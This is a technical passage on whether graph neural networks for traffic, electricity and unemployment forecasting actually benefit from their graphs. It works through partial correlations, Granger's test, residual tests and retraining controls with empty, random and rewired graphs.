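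Martin and colleagues looked for this extra information in the benchmark datasets. For each node, they summed the neighbours' values at each time, weighted by the adjacency matrix. They then fitted two regressions on the node's own value τ steps ago, one for the node's current value and one for the neighbours' sum τ steps ago. The correlation between the two sets of residuals, called the partial correlation, measures how closely the node's current value follows its neighbours' past values after allowing for its own value at the same past time.

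We can also calculate it from three ordinary correlations:

partial correlation = (s − ac) / √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)).

Here a is the node's autocorrelation at lag τ, s is the correlation between the node's current value and the neighbours' sum τ steps earlier, and c is the correlation between the node and its neighbours at the same moment. In the two-node example, a = 0.975, s = 0.936 and c = 0.95, which gives a partial correlation of 0.14. Its square, 0.02, is the share of the squared error that the neighbour removes.

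In the six traffic datasets, Martin and colleagues found strong ordinary correlations with the neighbours' past values, but relatively small partial correlations. The partial correlations persisted over many lags, so the neighbours may add a little information at both short and long horizons. In every dataset, autocorrelation was stronger than the correlation with neighbours. PedalMe's record was too short to show a clear pattern.

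The partial correlations also varied much more between nodes than the autocorrelations did. On PEMS-BAY, the variation relative to the typical size was 0.56 for partial correlations and 0.09 for autocorrelations. Part of this difference arises because weak correlations tend to have high relative variation. But the difference may also mean that a GNN with the same weights for every sensor uses the neighbours well at some sensors and badly at others.

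GNNs tended to have a larger lead over linear models that used only a node's own past on datasets with stronger partial correlations. But those datasets also tended to have stronger autocorrelation and more uniform nodes, and Martin and colleagues had too few datasets to separate these influences.

A small partial correlation doesn't prove that the neighbours are useless. The method detects only linear relationships, so it can miss a neighbour that matters only when traffic is close to a standstill. It tests only the links and weights of one chosen graph. Adding up the neighbours' values can hide opposite effects, such as those of upstream and downstream sensors. The method also considers only one lag at a time.

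The method can also exaggerate the neighbours' value, because it accounts for only one of the node's own past readings, and the others may contain the same information as the neighbours. *New tools for network time series with an application to COVID-19 hospitalisations* (2023) describes a related measure that also removes the linear effects of the lags in between and of closer neighbours. The lag and distance beyond which this measure drops sharply indicate how many past readings and how wide a neighbourhood a linear model needs.

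### Granger's test

Granger's test, named after the economist Clive Granger, handles several lags at once by comparing two regressions. The first predicts a node's next value from its own last p values. The second adds the last q values of a neighbour or of the neighbours' average. If S₀ and S₁ are the two sums of squared residuals, and the second regression has k coefficients and n observations, the test statistic is

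F = [(S₀ − S₁)/q] / [S₁/(n − k)].

Granger's test directly checks the assumption behind graph forecasting. A large F is evidence that adding the neighbours' past improves a forecast based on the node's own past.

With enough data, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant. In the two-node example with p = q = 1, F reaches its 5 per cent threshold of about 3.8 with roughly 190 observations. With the 24,000 time steps of METR-LA's training data, F would be about 480, although the neighbour would still reduce the RMSE by only 1 per cent. The reduction in error on later data is therefore more informative than the p-value, and the Clark–West test is suited to comparing the models' errors on those data. Testing each of 207 sensors separately at the 5 per cent level would also produce about ten false positives if no neighbour mattered.

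A significant result doesn't show that one node affects another. If a storm slows traffic at one sensor and reaches a second sensor ten minutes later, the first sensor's readings will help predict the second's even if no car travels between them. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) describes this effect of a delayed common input. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated two unconnected series with a hidden common cause and showed that such a cause can produce false positives. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) warns that a graph built from such tests can contain links that no underlying mechanism explains.

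The first sensor is still useful for forecasting when the model has no direct data on the storm. Both regressions should include the time of day and, if available, rainfall data. Otherwise the neighbours may seem to add information that an own-history model could have received as an input.

Transfer entropy extends Granger's idea to nonlinear relationships. It measures how much a neighbour's past reduces the uncertainty about a node's next value, beyond what the node's own past already does. *Memory Prediction Excess* (2026) explains that simpler measures of shared information can't separate the neighbour's contribution from the two series' shared history. For normally distributed series, transfer entropy is half the logarithm of the ratio of the squared error without the neighbour's past to the squared error with it, so it adds nothing to the linear comparison. For other series it can detect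 more than the linear comparison does, but estimating it reliably takes more data.

*SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) calculates transfer entropy on residual series so that slow global trends don't dominate the result. It then subtracts the average transfer entropy obtained with randomised copies of the neighbour's series. These copies keep the neighbour's autocorrelation but lose its timing relative to the node, so any transfer entropy they produce is estimation error.

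### Movement that all nodes share

A common trend can make even arbitrary links look useful, as with US state unemployment, where one component accounts for 93 per cent of the variation. Maru and colleagues write each state's standardised rate as

zᵢ(t) = c(t) + rᵢ(t),

where c is the national component and rᵢ is the state's own departure from it. Suppose for simplicity that c has a variance of 0.93 and affects all states equally, while the departures have a variance of 0.07 and are unrelated. The average of any five other states then explains 92 per cent of the variance in a state's current rate. A network that forecasts levels can use this average to lower its error, even if its links are random. The state's own last rate would be a better guide, but some networks don't pass it on intact.

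Maru and colleagues therefore trained their networks to predict changes. The target H steps ahead is

zᵢ(t+H) − zᵢ(t) = [c(t+H) − c(t)] + [rᵢ(t+H) − rᵢ(t)],

and adding the predicted change to the last value gives the forecast of the level. The last value already includes the current national level, so a graph can't improve the score just by helping the network to recover it.

Predicting the change instead of the level removes only part of the false evidence, because the inputs are still levels and the target still contains the future change in the national component. If a linear model has the node's last value among its inputs, the change target leaves its forecasts the same, because subtracting the last value from the target only lowers that value's least-squares coefficient by 1.

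Neighbours can also improve a forecast when the states are not linked. Suppose that c is a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.99 and each rᵢ is one with φ = 0.8. The best forecast from a state's own last rate has a squared error of 0.0461. Adding the average of any five other states lowers it to 0.0441, about 4 per cent less, because comparing a state with others helps to separate lasting national movements from local departures that will soon fade. A graph of random links would give the same gain, which may be why random graphs did about as well as state borders in the experiments by Maru and colleagues.

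To test whether particular links matter, we can include the average over all nodes in both of Granger's regressions. The neighbours then have to improve the forecast beyond what this average and the node's own past provide. Maru and colleagues do something similar when they choose neighbours by correlation. They convert each series to changes and subtract the average change across all nodes at each time, so that the common movement doesn't determine which nodes look related. This removes the common movement fully only if it affects all nodes equally.

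They also measured how similar neighbouring nodes remained after removing the largest common component. Traffic speeds and electricity demand kept more of this similarity than unemployment did. This makes it more plausible that the links are useful for traffic and electricity, but similarity at the same moment doesn't show that a neighbour's past improves a forecast.

### Effects that travel and readings that are noisy

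Neighbours help most when an effect reaches them first. Suppose one sensor always records exactly what a neighbour recorded three steps earlier, and both follow the autoregression with φ = 0.98. Their values at the same moment have a correlation of 0.94, almost the same as in the first example. But the neighbour's last three readings predict the sensor's next three values perfectly. Even at twelve steps, the neighbour cuts the error by 21 per cent, because its latest reading is the value the sensor will record three steps later.

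A test has to include the right lag to find this gain. The sensor's next value is the value its neighbour recorded two steps ago, so a regression on only the latest reading from each sensor would reduce the one-step error by 32 per cent instead of eliminating it.

Noise gives neighbours a second way to help. If every reading in the first example has independent measurement noise with a variance of 0.05, the neighbour becomes much more valuable:

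| Readings in the forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Node's last reading | 0.145 |
| Node's last two readings | 0.130 |
| Last reading of both nodes | 0.129 |
| Node's last two readings and neighbour's last | 0.122 |

The neighbour's reading now reduces the error by 10.5 per cent instead of 2, because combining two readings cancels some of the noise. But adding the node's own previous reading instead reduces the error almost as much. If both models have the node's last two readings, the neighbour's gain drops to 6 per cent. So if a test includes only one of the node's own readings, some of the gain from the neighbours may be noise reduction that the node's earlier readings could also provide.

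Campagne and colleagues used simulations to study the effect of noise. They generated true temperatures at 60 locations, with nearby locations correlated, and calculated each location's electricity demand from its true temperature. The models had to estimate demand from a single noisy temperature reading per location. They compared a GNN that averaged information from neighbours in two rounds, a control version of the same network with no links between locations, a separate ordinary network for each location, and one large network that took all the readings as input.

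The GNN had the lowest or nearly the lowest error in every setting. With 5 per cent of the training data, its RMSE was about 0.40 in standardised units, compared with 0.85 for the separate networks and more than 1.7 for the large one. When the number of locations rose from 12 to 250, the GNN's error fell from about 0.38 to 0.29, while the large network's rose from 0.66 to 1.13. The large network had access to every reading but still had high errors, probably because it had too many weights to estimate.

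Two further results suggest that the GNN's advantage came from cancelling noise. The control network without links matched the GNN when the readings had no noise, and the GNN's lead over the separate networks shrank to about 0.02 when the locations' temperatures were unrelated.

The simulation favoured models that use the graph. Campagne and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the data so that neighbours would be useful, and the models had no earlier readings to average.

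### Correlation left in the residuals

After training a model, we can also check whether its residuals are still correlated. Zambon and Alippi (2022), in *AZ-whiteness test*, proposed a method that uses only the signs of the residuals. It considers two kinds of pairs: residuals of linked nodes at the same time, and consecutive residuals of the same node. A pair counts as +1 if both residuals have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. With a weight w for each pair, the test statistic is

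C = Σ w × (±1) / √(Σ w²).

If all the weights are equal, C is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the square root of the number of pairs. When the residuals are independent and have a median of zero, each pair is equally likely to agree or disagree. With many pairs, C then approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the usual 5 per cent threshold is ±1.96. The residuals don't have to be normal or have the same distribution at every node.

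As a small example, take three sensors in a row, with links between A and B and between B and C. Their residuals over four time steps, in miles per hour, are:

| Sensor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

There are eight pairs of linked sensors, two at each step. Six agree in sign and two disagree, so the spatial statistic is 4/√8 = 1.41. Of the nine pairs of consecutive residuals, five agree and four disagree, so the temporal statistic is 1/√9 = 0.33. The combined test gives both parts the same variance, so its value is (1.41 + 0.33)/√2 = 1.24. None of the three is significant. With the same proportions over 100 times as many pairs, the spatial statistic would be 14.1.

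Cini and colleagues applied the test to simulated data in which neighbours mattered. A recurrent network that used only each node's own history had a spatial statistic of 53.5 and a mean absolute error of 0.400. The graph models had spatial statistics between −0.3 and −0.1 and an error of about 0.319, almost exactly the lowest possible. The test correctly identified only the own-history network as missing information.

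The combined statistic can hide such a problem. In a second simulation, where the nodes also behaved differently from one another, the own-history network had a temporal statistic of 10.8 and a spatial statistic of −10.1. These almost cancelled out, giving a combined value of 0.5. Researchers should therefore report the two parts separately.

On real traffic data, the spatial test rejected every model that Zambon and Alippi tried, including DCRNN and Graph WaveNet, with p-values below 0.001. On PEMS-BAY, a recurrent network that took all the sensors as one input had a one-step error of 2.02 miles per hour, compared with 0.84 for Graph WaveNet, yet the test rejected both equally clearly. Subtracting the median from the residuals made no difference.

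METR-LA's test set has roughly ten million pairs of linked residuals, so the test detects even negligible correlations. If they all had equal weight and the residuals were normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.001 would be significant.

A spatial rejection also doesn't show that the neighbours' past could improve the forecast. The test compares residuals from the same moment, and an unforeseeable event can affect two sensors at once. In the two-node example, the shocks must have a correlation of about 0.6 for the nodes to have a correlation of 0.95. These shocks are the residuals of the best possible forecast, and they agree in sign 70 per cent of the time, so the test would typically reject that forecast after about two dozen steps.

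Comparing each node's residual with its neighbours' previous residuals would be closer to the forecasting question, and the same statistic works for those pairs, but the correlation can be very weak. In the two-node example, it is only 0.03 after the best own-value forecast. Detecting it would take about 12,000 pairs, compared with about 190 observations for Granger's test.

Correlation between a node's consecutive one-step residuals is better evidence that a model can improve, because the earlier residual is known when the model makes the next forecast. This doesn't hold for longer horizons, where the forecasts overlap and the model makes the next one before the earlier residual is known.

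Problems in the data can also cause residuals to be correlated. In *Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data*, Zambon and Alippi (2023) rescaled the statistic to lie between −1 and 1 so that they could compare sensors and time periods with different numbers of pairs. About 8 per cent of METR-LA's readings are missing, and they filled the gaps by repeating earlier values. In the stretch of data they examined, the scores of all the models were high in two periods with filled-in readings, although the forecast errors there were not much larger than usual. The scores can show where residuals are correlated, but Zambon and Alippi caution that they don't show why, or how much a better model could reduce the error.

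## Retraining without the graph, or with a false one

Partial correlations and Granger's test can show that neighbours' readings contain extra information, but they can't show that a particular GNN uses it. To test that, we can retrain the GNN without the graph, or with a false one, and compare the errors on the test data. Unlike deleting the edges from a trained model, retraining lets the network learn to predict without the neighbours' readings.

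### Five controls

The controls below start with the simplest model and end with the one most like the full GNN.

1. Train a separate own-history model for each node. The gap between its error and the GNN's is the total gain to explain.
2. Train one own-history model with shared weights on all the nodes. Its improvement over the separate models is the gain from parameter sharing.
3. Train the GNN itself with an empty graph. It has the same layers, the same number of weights and the same training routine as the full GNN, but no node receives another node's data. Its improvement over the shared model comes from the network's design, and the full GNN's improvement over it comes from the edges.
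4. Train the GNN on a random graph. If the error stays the same, the model may benefit from reading other nodes, but it doesn't need these particular ones.
5. Train the GNN on a rewired graph, which gives each node as many links as before but arbitrary partners. A random graph can also change the number of links, so rewiring is the cleaner test of whether the choice of partners matters.

The first three controls split the total gain exactly:

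E(separate) − E(GNN) = [E(separate) − E(shared)] + [E(shared) − E(empty)] + [E(empty) − E(GNN)].

To rewire a graph, we pick two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and swap their partners to get A–D and C–B. Each node still has as many links as before. Campagne and colleagues made ten swaps per link.

How to empty the graph depends on the layer. In H = σ(XW₁ + ÂXW₂), setting the adjacency matrix to zero leaves XW₁, the term for each node's own value, intact. The older layer merges the two terms, so each node must keep its link to itself or the network receives no data. Emptying the graph in a merged layer also stops the averaging that blurs a node's own value with its neighbours' values. Comparing the models trained with and without the graph then measures the benefit of the neighbours' information minus the accuracy lost to blurring.

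### Why removing the graph module is a weaker test

Many papers remove the whole graph module instead of emptying the graph. *SpikeSTAG* (2025) does this on PEMS-BAY and attributes the rise in error to the loss of spatial context. *Towards Scalable and Structured Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2025) removes attention between nearby nodes from a model tested on the LargeST datasets. Errors rise by up to 19 per cent, which the paper attributes to local spatial correlation.

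Removing a module also removes layers and weights, and the smaller network might have done worse even if the neighbours' data were useless. *SpikeSTAG* includes a version with a standard graph convolution in place of its own module, but that version also uses the neighbours' data. Keeping the module and removing every edge from its graph would separate the effect of the neighbours' data from the effect of the extra layers and weights.

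One of the eight GNNs that Campagne and colleagues tuned on the UK feeders used no data from neighbouring nodes, because the settings chosen on validation data limited its graph convolution to each node's own features. Its RMSE for total demand was still 167.3 kWh, 29 per cent lower than the shared neural network's 236.5 kWh. The other seven GNNs ranged from 140.6 to 203.7 kWh. Anyone comparing one of these GNNs only with the shared network would have credited the graph with a large gain that a GNN's extra layers can produce without it.

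If we delete only the road graph from a model that also learns an adjacency matrix, such as Graph WaveNet, information can still pass between sensors through the learned matrix, and the test compares one graph with another. An empty-graph control must also switch off the learned matrix, any attention between nodes, and any inputs calculated from other nodes' readings.

### Sharing, network design and edges on UK feeders

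Campagne and colleagues ran the full set of comparisons on the 500 UK feeders. The models forecast the next 48 half-hours at each feeder from its last 48 readings and the calendar. The graph linked two feeders if either was among the five most strongly related to the other in the training data.

The histories were deliberately short, to test whether sharing weights or using neighbours' data could make up for a lack of data. The 30-hour history contains 60 forecast starting times, half an hour apart, with 48 used for fitting and 12 for validation. The 10-day history contains 481 starting times. The errors below are RMSEs on standardised data, averaged over feeders and three training runs, so every feeder counts equally.

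| Model | 30 hours | 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Same half-hour yesterday | 0.9776 | 0.9600 |
| Separate neural networks | 1.0509 | 0.8956 |
| Separate linear models | 0.9519 | 0.8662 |
| Shared linear model | 0.8922 | 0.8286 |
| Shared neural network | 0.9074 | 0.8013 |
| GNN with an empty graph | 0.8894 | 0.7941 |
| GNN with the true graph | 0.8808 | 0.7745 |

Starting from the separate neural networks, the gain splits as follows:

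| Source of the gain | 30 hours | 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | 0.1435 (84%) | 0.0943 (78%) |
| Network design | 0.0180 (11%) | 0.0072 (6%) |
| Edges | 0.0086 (5%) | 0.0196 (16%) |
| Total | 0.1702 | 0.1211 |

The edges reduce the empty-graph GNN's error by 1.0 per cent with 30 hours of history and by 2.5 per cent with 10 days. Without the empty-graph control, Campagne and colleagues would have credited the edges with an error reduction of 0.0266 at 30 hours, three times the reduction measured with the control.

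They calculated 95 per cent intervals by resampling the feeders. At 30 hours, the interval is 0.1364 to 0.1510 for sharing, 0.0052 to 0.0120 for the edges and 0.1612 to 0.1793 for the total. At 10 days, the interval for the edges is 0.0166 to 0.0228. Resampling the training runs as well widens the intervals for the edges to 0.0029 to 0.0146 at 30 hours and 0.0119 to 0.0277 at 10 days, but both still exclude zero. All the results come from the same three test days in February 2024, so the intervals don't measure how the gain might vary with the season or the weather.

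The separate neural networks are a weak starting point. Each had to fit 6,832 weights from 48 overlapping examples, and at 30 hours they did worse than repeating yesterday's values. Starting from the separate linear models instead reduces the total gain at 30 hours to 0.071. The shared neural network accounts for 63 per cent of that gain, the GNN's design for 25 per cent and the edges for 12 per cent. At 10 days, the shares are 71, 8 and 21 per cent.

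Replacing separate linear models with a shared neural network changes both the type of model and whether it is shared. Sharing alone, with the model kept linear, closes 84 per cent of the gap to the GNN with 30 hours of history and 41 per cent with 10 days. At 30 hours, the shared linear model's error is within 1.3 per cent of the GNN's.

A model can also use neighbours without being a GNN. Campagne and colleagues gave the shared neural network the average of the neighbours' inputs as an additional input. Its errors were then 0.8941 and 0.7707, and the differences from the GNN's errors could be due to chance. Without that input, the shared network trained 12 to 35 times faster than the GNN.

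### Does it matter which feeders are linked?

The training graph counted a link between two feeders twice if it had been selected for both, whereas the rewired graphs counted every link once. For a fair comparison, Campagne and colleagues retrained the GNN on the true graph with each link counted once. The gain from using the edges was then 0.0069 at 30 hours and 0.0191 at 10 days. Rewiring removed 52 per cent of the 30-hour gain and 93 per cent of the 10-day gain.

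Those figures used only one rewired graph for each training run. At 30 hours, Campagne and colleagues then drew ten rewired graphs and trained three times on each. The true graph gave an error of 0.8825, while the rewired graphs ranged from 0.8862 to 0.8954 and averaged 0.8905. That average is slightly worse than the empty graph's 0.8894, so on average rewiring removed the whole gain from using the true graph. The share of the gain lost varied from 53 to 188 per cent between rewired graphs, so a result from a single one can be misleading.

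The true graph beat all ten rewired ones. If it were no better than a rewired graph, it would still come first out of eleven about 9 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires at least 19 rewired graphs.

Adding the neighbours' average to the inputs of the separate neural networks lowered the error by 0.0514 at 30 hours, or 30 per cent of the total gain. That is far more than it contributed after the networks shared weights, but the average of arbitrary feeders gave 96 to 99 per cent of the same improvement. A network with very little data of its own probably benefits from any average that reflects the general level of demand. Most of that benefit disappears once the networks share weights, and the small gain that remains depends on using the right feeders.

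The comparison also depends on the error measure. When Campagne and colleagues scored total demand at 30 hours instead of individual feeders, the GNN had an RMSE of 348.6 kWh, compared with 334.9 for its empty-graph version and 329.7 for the shared neural network, so a network operator who needs only the total would have had no reason to use the graph. Errors at individual feeders partly cancel in the total, and they cancelled less for the GNN.

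The quality of the graph also affects the result. Campagne and colleagues first built the graph from the longer record, even for the 30-hour test. When they rebuilt it from the 30-hour training data alone, the gain from the edges doubled to 0.0172. They don't explain why, but links that reflect recent behaviour may suit a short forecast better.

### Electricity clients and French regions

The edges made no reliable difference on a second dataset, which records the hourly electricity consumption of 319 clients. The models forecast the next hour from 11 or 60 days of history.

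| Model | 11 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neural networks | 0.3030 | 0.2776 |
| Shared neural network | 0.2804 | 0.2770 |
| GNN with an empty graph | 0.2827 | 0.2797 |
| GNN with the true graph | 0.2775 | 0.2752 |

The edges seem to lower error by 0.0051 at 11 days and 0.0046 at 60 days. Counting each link once reduces these gains to 0.0033 and 0.0002. When Campagne and colleagues resampled the training runs as well as the clients, both intervals included zero. At 60 days, rewired graphs gave an error 0.0082 lower than the true graph. This may be because rewiring raised the number of clients within two links from about 44 to 76, so the two-layer GNN drew on more clients, but chance could also explain a difference of this size.

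Campagne and colleagues repeated the 11-day test on four earlier periods. Giving the separate networks their neighbours' average raised the error in all five periods, by 0.011 to 0.022. Sharing accounted for −50 to 111 per cent of the GNN's lead over the separate networks, so the percentage from one period may not hold in the next.

The neighbours add little even though linked clients behave alike, with an average correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.53 for arbitrary pairs. Moran's I measures how similar linked nodes are at the same moment, and a value near zero means they are no more similar than chance would produce. It was 0.56 for consumption but only 0.08 for the residuals of a linear model fitted to each client's own history. A client's own history therefore contains most of the information its neighbours could add.

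Campagne and colleagues trained MTGNN, a network that learns its own graph, with and without message passing. Message passing over the learned graph lowered the error by 0.0127 and 0.0072 on the feeders and by 0.0068 on the clients at 11 days, but raised it by 0.0059 on the clients at 60 days. MTGNN did worse than the GNN with the fixed graph in all four tests.

Even when edges help a GNN, they may only be compensating for the weights it shares across nodes. On the 12 French regions, with the same settings for every model, adding edges lowered the GNN's RMSE from 918 to 891 MW, but separate networks for each region, which used no data from neighbouring regions, reached 876 MW. This ranking depends on the settings. After tuning, the best GNN reached 891 MW and the separate networks 922 MW.

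### How the neighbours' data enters the model

A GNN may also do badly because its design makes poor use of a helpful graph. Maru and colleagues tested this by keeping the graph fixed and changing where message passing happens. They forecast unemployment in the US states one month ahead, traffic speeds on METR-LA one hour ahead, and electricity demand in 52 US grid areas 12 hours ahead. Their graphs came from state borders, road distances and grid connections.

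All the models process the readings with a GRU, as DCRNN does. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total observed value, averaged over three training runs.

| Where message passing takes place | Unemployment | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (own-history GRU) | 1.63 | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Before the GRU | 1.68 | 7.95 | 9.90 |
| Inside the GRU's gates | 1.42 | 8.09 | 10.43 |
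| After each memory update | 1.85 | 8.08 | 10.73 |
| Once, after the GRU | 1.57 | 7.96 | 9.21 |
| Once, after the GRU, with a fusion gate | 1.36 | 7.64 | 5.27 |

On electricity, the same graph gives an error 15 per cent below the own-history GRU's in one design and 74 per cent above it in another. The fusion gate makes the difference. It forms a weighted average of the node's own features and the graph features,

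(1 − α) × own + α × graph,

and learns the weight α from the data. The other four designs pass a node's own data on mostly as part of an average with its neighbours' data. This matches the simulations by Martin and colleagues, in which a separate path for the node's own value rescued a GNN that had merged the two.

Someone who tested only one of those four designs on electricity might have concluded that the grid connections were useless. The designs also differ in their number of weights, so timing and gating may not explain the whole difference. Results for the four designs without a fusion gate varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 3.0 percentage points on electricity. On unemployment, the spread was so large that the ranking means little.

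### Which graph works best

Maru and colleagues then kept the design with the fusion gate and changed the graph:

| Graph | Unemployment | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (own-history GRU) | 1.63 | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Borders, roads or grid connections | 1.36 | 7.64 | 5.27 |
| Random partners, same number of links per node | 1.27 | 7.81 | 5.31 |
| All links rewired, same overall density | 1.26 | 7.56 | 5.36 |
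| Five nodes with the best-correlated levels | 1.25 | 7.48 | 5.11 |
| Five nodes with the best-correlated residual changes | 1.23 | 6.87 | 5.00 |

On electricity, the grid connections lower the error by 0.91 points and random partners lower it by 0.87, so nearly all of the gain is unrelated to which areas the grid connects. The gain might come from using data from other areas, whichever they are, or from the extra layer and the fusion gate, which the own-history GRU doesn't have. Maru and colleagues did not train the gated model with an empty graph, so we can't tell which.

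The traffic data give the best evidence that the choice of partners matters. The model using a graph built from residual changes (each sensor's changes minus the average change across all sensors) has an error 11 per cent below the own-history GRU's, compared with 3 per cent below for the model using a graph built from correlated levels. Both graphs give each sensor the same number of chosen neighbours, and the models differ only in which sensors they link. The model using the road graph does slightly worse than the one using its rewired version, so the useful partners are not simply the nearest ones by road.

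No graph stands out on unemployment. Maru and colleagues write that all the graphs fall between 1.23 and 1.27 per cent, although their table gives 1.36 for state borders. All five graphs beat the own-history GRU's average, but that model's standard deviation over three runs was 0.40 points.

Their tables also give no score for persistence, which would be a strong baseline for unemployment. If a state's rate is 4 per cent, stays the same in half of all months and moves by 0.1 points in the rest, persistence has an average error of 1.25 per cent. The networks predict the change from the last value, so a network that had learned nothing and always predicted zero change would have the same error. Without the persistence score, we can compare the graphs with one another but can't tell whether any of them improves on repeating last month's rate.

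### True, random and identity graphs on traffic

*Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series* (Cini, Zambon and Alippi, 2023) reports a similar test with an attention-based traffic model, in which the graph determines which sensors can exchange information. The identity graph links each sensor only to itself, so it serves as an empty-graph control. The table gives mean absolute errors in miles per hour.

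| Graph | METR-LA, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2.842 | 3.264 | 3.740 | 2.013 |
| Random | 2.801 | 3.160 | 3.517 | 1.897 |
| True | 2.720 | 3.106 | 3.556 | 1.993 |
| All sensors linked | 2.727 | 3.049 | 3.411 | 1.929 |

On METR-LA, the road graph lowers the error by 4 to 5 per cent at every horizon. Random links give a third of that gain at 15 minutes and two thirds at 30 minutes, and at 60 minutes they do better than the road graph. On PEMS-BAY at 60 minutes, the road graph lowers the error by 1 per cent, while random links lower it by 6 per cent.

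This pattern is consistent with congestion spreading from sensor to sensor, which makes nearby sensors the most useful for short forecasts. For forecasts an hour ahead, the state of the whole network may be more useful, and random links sample more of it than local links do. On METR-LA, linking all the sensors gives the lowest error in the table at 30 and 60 minutes.

The random graphs also had more links than the road graphs, because Cini and colleagues connected each pair of sensors with a probability of 10 per cent. The random graphs had about 21 links per sensor on METR-LA and 32 on PEMS-BAY, compared with roughly seven in the road graphs. The extra links may explain why the random graphs did well at 60 minutes, and only a test with a rewired graph could rule out that explanation.

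The same paper's comparison on hourly air quality is harder to interpret. A GNN with a graph of nearby stations had an error 8 per cent lower than an own-history GRU's in Beijing and 6 per cent lower in Tianjin. But the GNN also had more layers, and the comparison included no version of it with an empty graph.

### Models without message passing

Two traffic models come close to GNNs without any message passing. One is STID, which predicts each sensor's readings from that sensor's own history and did about as well as Graph WaveNet. *Spatial-Temporal Identity* (2022) introduced it because a shared network can't easily distinguish similar readings from different places and times. STID's learned numbers for each sensor and time help it tell them apart.

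STID's accuracy shows that much of a GNN's gain over a plain shared model doesn't require neighbours. Neighbours may still help, though, since D²STGNN had lower errors.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?*, proposed SimST, which also learns a list of numbers for each sensor. On five datasets, the average errors of its most accurate version overall ranged from 2.5 per cent below Graph WaveNet's to 3.3 per cent above. In speed tests, SimST's fastest version made forecasts up to 39 times faster than the GNNs.

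Unlike STID, SimST uses data from neighbouring sensors. For the two speed datasets, its inputs include the past readings of up to three nearby sensors in each direction along the road, and the average over all directly linked sensors. These inputs replace message passing, so SimST's accuracy can't show that a sensor's own history is enough.

The test in which Liu and colleagues removed those inputs is more informative. Removing them made only a marginal difference on PeMSD4, a traffic-count dataset whose sensors average 1.1 links each, and a larger difference on METR-LA, whose sensors average 7.3. Removing the sensors' learned numbers clearly raised the error on both datasets.

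The training method also contributed to SimST's results. For GNNs, each training sample usually covers the whole network at one moment, whereas SimST trains on a random mix of sensors and times. Without this mixing, SimST did worse than the best GNNs. Liu and colleagues also took many of the GNNs' scores from the original papers, so differences of 2 or 3 per cent may come from differences in set-up.

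### A random graph that removed the gain

Pillai (2025), in *Graph-Augmented LSTM for Forecasting Sparse Anomalies in Graph-Structured Time Series*, found that the choice of links was essential. To detect anomalies, an LSTM predicted each sensor's next reading, and the system raised an alarm when the error exceeded a threshold. METR-LA has no labelled anomalies, so Pillai added sudden drops in speed at some sensors. The second dataset, Yahoo S5, has labelled anomalies, and Pillai linked related series by hand.

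The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the system finds. The random graphs kept the original distribution of links per node, so they were similar to rewired graphs.

| Graph | METR-LA | Yahoo S5 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.77 | 0.75 |

By these scores, random links lost all of the gain and did further harm, although Pillai writes that they lost about half of it. The harm may arise because the model always adds the average of the neighbours' hidden states to each node's own state, with no learned weight to reduce the effect of unhelpful neighbours. A fusion gate could learn to ignore them.

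Comparing the true graph with a random one can therefore overstate the true graph's benefit. On METR-LA, the true graph's lead is 0.08 over random links but only 0.05 over no links, and the 0.05 is the actual benefit of using the graph.

The result is weaker evidence about forecasting than the tests on traffic and electricity. Pillai reports no forecast errors, no repeated training runs and only one random graph per dataset. A neighbour can also help detect an anomaly without improving ordinary forecasts. For example, if one sensor's speed suddenly drops while the sensors around it stay steady, a fault is more likely than a traffic jam.

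### What each outcome shows

The table applies when all the models have been tuned equally and trained several times, and the differences between models are larger than the variation between runs.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The GNN beats separate models, but a shared own-history model does as well | The gain comes from parameter sharing |
| The GNN beats the shared model, but the empty-graph GNN does as well | The gain comes from the network's design |
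| The true graph beats the empty graph, but rewired graphs do as well | Reading other nodes helps, but the choice of partners doesn't matter, and a simple average over many nodes may be enough |
| The true graph beats both the empty graph and many rewired ones | The model gains from these particular links at this horizon |
| A rewired graph beats the true graph | The chosen links are a poor guide to which nodes are useful, or a wider view of the network helps more |
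| The empty graph beats the true graph | This combination of graph and design does harm, but another graph, or a separate path for each node's own value, might still help |
| The true graph beats the empty graph, but persistence beats both | The edges improve a model that isn't yet worth using |

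## What a trained model reads: altering its inputs

Retraining can show whether a GNN forecasts better with its graph, but each run may take hours, and someone who downloads a trained model may not have the data or code to repeat the training. Faster tests keep the model's weights fixed. Some compare its forecasts with the observations to check whether it mostly copies the last value. Others alter the inputs or the graph to check whether the forecasts depend on neighbouring nodes, although that dependence may not make them much more accurate.

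### Comparing predicted and observed changes

A model that copies the last value predicts almost no change, which we can check in three steps:

1. For each forecast, calculate the predicted change, g = ŷ(T+h) − y(T), and the observed change, c = y(T+h) − y(T).
2. Divide the mean of g² by the mean of c². A ratio near zero means that the model stays close to persistence.
3. Regress g on c. Without an intercept, the slope is Σgc / Σc².

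The slope is 0 for persistence and 1 for a perfect forecast. It is also close to 0 for a model that adds random noise to the last value, so telling this model apart from persistence requires the ratio in step 2.

A low slope doesn't prove that a model is poor. The errors of the best possible forecast are uncorrelated with its predicted changes, so its slope equals its skill against persistence in squared error. In the autoregression with φ = 0.98, that slope is only 0.01 at one step and 0.108 at twelve, so the best model using only a series' own history would look much like a copy of the last value.

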